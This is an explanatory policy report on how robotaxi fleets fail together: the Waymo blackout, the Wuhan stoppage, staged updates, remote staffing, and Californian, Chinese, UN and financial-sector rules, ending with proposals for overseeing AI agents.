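| What all cars would share | Known problem | What each company would keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first at a narrow gap, including a tie-break | Cars that both wait | Planning software |
| How a car shows that it is yielding | People who brake late behind automated cars | Sensors and recognition software |
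| Message format for closed areas | Robotaxis that block emergency crews | Networks and servers |
| What a car does at a dark signal or without a connection | Cars that stop in traffic | Maps, remote staff and backup plans |

A standard should specify a result that a regulator can test and let each company choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require a car to leave the traffic lane within a minute of losing its connection, wherever there is room.

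California has introduced one such common interface. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, lets emergency officials send companies an electronic message that closes an area to their cars. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. Every company must obey the same kind of message, but each builds its own system for passing it on to its cars.

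This could have helped during the December 2025 blackout, when a Waymo delayed firefighters in Chinatown although a dispatcher had told the company to keep its cars away. But the two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car already stuck at a dark signal, waiting for remote staff to answer, might still have been in the way.

### What separate systems cost

Using several driving systems requires more testing than using one. If k systems share the road, there are k(k + 1)/2 pairings to check, counting each system with itself. That is one pairing for one system, six for three and 15 for five. If three companies are each partway through an update, with old and new versions both in use, six programs are on the road and the number of pairings rises to 21. Simulators can run many of these encounters, but each company would need its rivals' software or a good imitation of it.

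Each system also gains experience more slowly. Suppose a fault causes one error per million miles. Cars with the fault must drive about 3 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one error. A fleet that drives 3.5 million miles a week covers that distance in six days, but a fleet a third of that size needs 18. Both fleets make about the same number of errors before anyone notices, because the smaller one drives fewer miles each day. However, a city with three systems has three sets of faults to find.

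Corrections can also be slower when several companies share a weakness. In June 2026 Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks once it had a repair for the work-zone fault. Several companies would each have to develop their own repair, and some would take longer than others. Changing a common standard can take even longer. The corrected version of TCAS came out almost six years after the Überlingen collision.

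### Would required diversity put worse drivers on the road?

A city could force diversity by capping the share of its robotaxis that any one driving system can control. But some passengers who would have ridden with the safest system would then have to use a less safe one.

Requiring robotaxis to use more than one driving system could lead to more injuries if the added system is less safe. Waymo's cars had about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 377 expected of human drivers on the same streets. If a city served only by Waymo required half of all robotaxi miles to come from a second system that was only as safe as human drivers, the average would rise to about 222, or about 155 more injury crashes per 100 million miles. If the second system's crash rate were only 20% higher than Waymo's, the increase would be about seven.

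Nobody has measured the harm from mass stoppages well enough to compare it with these figures. The blackout delayed an ambulance and fire crews, and such delays can be fatal, but preventing a few such evenings seems unlikely to justify 155 injury crashes. Cruise's cars would have counted towards diversity in San Francisco, although their crash rate was considerably higher than Waymo's. The case for a cap should strengthen as fleets grow, because the harm from a complete stoppage can grow faster than the number of cars.

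Regulators can avoid most of this problem by requiring every system to meet the same safety standard and setting no quotas. A quota could cause more crashes without providing much protection, because separately written driving software may still fail on the same difficult cases. Regulators can also require diversity in the infrastructure, such as a second mobile network or support centre. This doesn't make cars drive worse, but it costs money and helps only if the two don't share a power supply or another cause of failure.

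### Releasing updates to a few cars first

An operator can install new software on a small test group of cars before the rest of the fleet. If the software is faulty, fewer cars are affected. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones.

Suppose a fleet of 4,000 cars drives 3.5 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, and 200 of them get the new release. Those 200 cars drive 175,000 miles a week. The table assumes that someone notices every error.

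| Errors per million miles | Chance of at least one error in the test group in a week | Time for a 95% chance | Expected errors per week if all cars had the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 17 weeks | 3.5 |
| 10 | 83% | 12 days | 35 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | About a day | 350 |

Waymo's software with the school-bus fault was already on most of its fleet when the first known error occurred. A slower release would have put the fault in fewer cars, but a small test group might not have met enough school buses to reveal it. Waymo could have sent the test cars along school routes or replayed encounters with buses in a simulator.

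A test group would not have revealed the weakness that the blackout exposed either. The requests for confirmation at dark signals were an old precaution, not part of a new release. A small group would also not have overloaded the remote staff, since 5% of the 829 Waymos in the affected area is about 41 cars, fewer than the company's 70 or so assistants. Only a simulation or drill with the full number of cars could have revealed the problem beforehand.

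The best-known evidence for staged release comes from ordinary computers. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The fault showed up almost immediately, so sending the update to a small group first would very probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages.

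### Going back to the previous version

If a new release causes trouble, the operator can reinstall the old one without waiting for engineers to find the cause. This might have shortened the 56 days between the first known school-bus error and the end of Waymo's repair. But Waymo would have had to weigh the old version's faults against the errors around buses.

Reverting to an earlier software version would have helped with floodwater or freeway work zones only if that version had handled them better. In those cases, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. A restriction is often the quicker remedy because engineers don't need to find the faulty code first. But it has to cover the right roads, and Waymo's first freeway restrictions in April didn't prevent the incidents in May.

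CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed needed repair by hand. A car that has stopped in traffic without a connection can't download the old version either, so operators need to keep a working version on the car. The UN's regulation on vehicle software updates, No. 156, requires a vehicle to be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

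### Leaving traffic without a network

A car should be able to get out of the way using only its own sensors, computer and stored map. This would have helped in Wuhan if the cars stopped because they lost their connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud servers, but cites no investigator or document. If the driving system itself failed, the cars would have needed a separate backup system to move them.

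Pulling off the road helps even if some cars fail to do it. The blockage formula gives a 64% chance that six stopped cars per lane will close a two-lane road one kilometre long. If two thirds of the cars pull off, two remain per lane and the chance falls to 11%.

Identical cars could cause a new problem by all heading for the same lay-by. An operator could assign each car a different stopping place while the cars are still connected, or the cars could choose at random. A car on a bridge or elevated road may have nowhere to pull over and would then have to drive on to the next exit, which requires more of its backup system than stopping does.

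The evidence that this would work is limited. At least one car in Wuhan eventually left the main carriageway. Waymo's cars parked themselves during the December blackout, but only after a command from the company. No operator seems to have published a trial in which it deliberately cut a large fleet's connection.

### Enough people for a bad day

The blackout showed that operators need enough remote staff for the worst hour. In the earlier invented example, each of 800 cars needs help after every five minutes of driving, and each answer takes a minute. If staff answered at once, about 133 requests would arrive per minute, so the operator would need more than 133 assistants, not the 70 it has. If the cars asked for help half as often, about 73 requests would arrive per minute, slightly more than the 70 assistants could handle. Halving the number of requests would help nearly as much as doubling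 the staff.

Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of questions by letting its staff mark an area as blacked out. It also told the March 2026 hearing that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But the SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would increase capacity. Without those figures or a public drill, outsiders can't judge whether the staff could handle another large blackout.

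Companies could save money by sharing reserve staff. This would work for problems that affect one fleet at a time, but in a blackout all the fleets would need extra staff at once. Sharing staff would also make separate fleets depend on the same people.

### Fewer cars in one place

An operator can limit how many of its cars enter a district, or hold some back before a large event. This might have reduced the number of Waymos stuck in San Francisco after the July 4 fireworks, and it would have spared the woman whose driveway the cars used to turn around. During the blackout, a limit would have reduced the number of stopped cars and requests for help.

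Passengers would wait longer for a ride, possibly on the evenings when they most want to avoid driving. The city would also need to count all the companies' cars together, because five companies could each stay within a separate limit and still fill the same street.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. In simulations of Manhattan, the chance of a blocked road rises quickly with the number of stopped cars, but the simulations don't test a limit on a real fleet. Waymo's flood and freeway restrictions show that an operator can quickly change where thousands of cars drive, but not how low the limit would need to be in a particular district.

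### China's permit freeze and draft standard

China's reported halt to new driverless permits after the Wuhan stoppage has ended. San Vicente reported on July 23, 2026 that authorisations were in force again after several months. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes a gradual restart and reports that the Chinese self-driving company Momenta obtained a licence in July to test robotaxis in Shenzhen.

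The freeze kept more cars off the road while officials investigated, but it also held back companies whose software and servers were unconnected to Baidu's. Separate systems protect a city's transport from one company's fault only if the authorities let the other companies carry on.

Baidu's return to Wuhan was more selective. Industry analysts told FintecDaily that the service had restarted on a small scale in outlying districts, where roads were simpler, and avoided the busy centre. Staging a release by area limits the harm from another failure, but success on simpler roads provides little evidence of how the cars would perform in the centre.

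A draft national standard deals more directly with shared failures. 凤凰网 reports that the standard's drafters completed the version for final approval on June 16, 2026. The standard would be mandatory and would require the driving system to choose a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Testing one car without a signal could check this, but it would not show what happens when a hundred cars lose their signal together and try to stop in the same places.

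### What California now requires

The DMV adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the United States. Several provisions match what went wrong in the blackout:

- **Emergency calls:** From July 2026, staff who know the car's situation must answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds. In December, one call to Waymo had lasted 53 minutes.
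- **Connections:** Companies must use a redundant communications network and describe what the car can do if the link fails.
- **Stopped cars:** Companies must report every quarter on cars that became immobilised.
- **Fleet size:** The DMV can cut the number of cars that a company runs each day in a given area, immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

The rules on remote staff are weaker. The California DMV requires companies to describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants must be available. It does not set a ratio of staff to cars or require companies to test how they handle a surge of requests. Waymo could presumably have written such a description before the blackout, when a small team was enough for ordinary days.

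To get a permit for driverless taxis in California, a company must test ordinary-sized cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies must say which standards and methods they used. This leaves room for different designs. But test miles mostly show how individual cars drive, and a safety case covers a failure of the whole fleet only if the company or the DMV thinks to include it.

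The list of changes that require an amended permit also has gaps. A company needs approval to enter new areas, use new types of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It doesn't need an amended permit to release new software or add cars in an area the DMV has already approved. Yet a software release can introduce the same fault in every car, and a larger fleet can overload staff who could handle a smaller one.

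In August 2026 California regulators gave Waymo final approval to serve the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, and the company said it would expand gradually (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). In November the state's DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they had entered work zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo had finished its recall repair for this kind of fault in June, but the regulator evidently didn't consider the problem solved.

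Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the United States, as CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports. That makes sense if cars in Phoenix run the same software as cars in San Francisco. A decision in one state can also remove a service in others, which is less likely when the states use different systems.

California also plans to fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, which suggests that the rule would sometimes apply. But a hundred cars that each block a different street for 20 minutes could do more harm than one that blocks a street for 40, and none of them would exceed the limit.

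### US federal and UN rules

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can demand information, investigate and press for a recall. It also requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A recall works well for a known software fault because the repair can reach every car. But the crash reports don't record a mass stoppage without a collision, and neither recalls nor crash reports test in advance whether a fleet can handle one.

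UN vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, though not in the United States or China. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can steer themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains ready to take over. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which approval tests check one vehicle at a time.

In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which was due for a vote that June. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, vehicle tests and reports from cars in use. The reports could reveal a fault common to many cars, and an auditor could ask about remote staff. But these checks concentrate on the manufacturer and its type of vehicle. They don't establish whether a city's roads would stay open if every car of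 that type stopped, because that also depends on how many cars the operator runs there.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A fleet could meet this standard on average and still be much more likely than human drivers to stop all at once.

### How financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further on firms that share a supplier. If many banks use one cloud company, the financial system has a single point of failure, even though each bank may have a sensible contract. Checking the banks one by one would not reveal this, much as testing single cars does not reveal an overloaded support centre.

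The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to consider whether a new technology contract would make them too dependent on one supplier. It also requires exit plans for important services and puts the most critical suppliers under direct European oversight. It neither requires banks to use different suppliers nor caps any supplier's share.

The UK introduced a similar regime for "critical third parties" in 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with specific scenarios and practise managing incidents. Reed, Austria and colleagues wrote in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) that they expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. They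 also reported that a parliamentary committee had recommended AI-specific stress tests by then.

A similar rule for robotaxis would cover the mobile networks, cloud servers and support centres that several fleets share. Regulators could require one drill in which every car in a district sends a help request within ten minutes, and another in which the main network fails. Companies could simulate most of this with their real staff and software, without blocking any streets. The drills would test how fleets handle the kind of event that overwhelmed Waymo in December, though they would not predict every failure.

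Contracts offer weaker control. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses serious problems and gives the regulator access. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about the behaviour of agents that even they can't fully predict. A small firm will probably have little power to insist on such promises.

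### The July 2026 proposals for AI agents

Reed and colleagues focus mainly on agentic AI, systems based on language models that decide for themselves how to reach a user's goal and then act. They argue that existing regulation holds the user responsible, although the companies that built and adapted the model have much of the knowledge about the risks. They also see risks to whole systems if agents trained on similar data choose the same strategy, or if many firms depend on a few model and cloud providers.

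The paper's claim that correlated behaviour by people is always intentional is too strong. In August 2007, separately run hedge funds sold the same shares at the same time without any agreement. The paper is a legal analysis with no new measurements of how often agents fail together, so its case for regulation depends on evidence from elsewhere. Microsoft funded the research and, as a large cloud and AI supplier, might be covered by such rules, but the paper still recommends regulating suppliers.

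Its main proposal is to monitor AI systems while they operate instead of reviewing failures afterwards. Human reviewers would have access to live records, and possibly the power to suspend a system. The Mills Review, prepared for the FCA in 2026, similarly recommended that the regulator use AI agents to supervise firms. It warned that changes in shared models and cloud platforms "can affect multiple firms simultaneously" without being visible inside any one firm. Someone who sees all the firms' records could notice these effects sooner. But if the supervising agents use the same models as the firms, they may miss the same errors, so the regulator has good reason to choose different ones.

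Firms that share a model also need to plan for its suspension. The EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk AI to suspend it when they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If forty banks use the same model, the discovery of one such risk could make them all switch it off on the same day. Each bank would need another way to continue essential work, and having a backup would help little if all forty had chosen the same one.

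Reed and colleagues suggest judging AI agents for now by whether they perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They add that firms already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue, and will have to accept it for AI too. This comparison works for one agent making one decision, but a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which a firm rarely has to worry about with a thousand employees. A standard for AI agents therefore also needs to limit how many decisions can depend on the same model before a person or a different system checks them.
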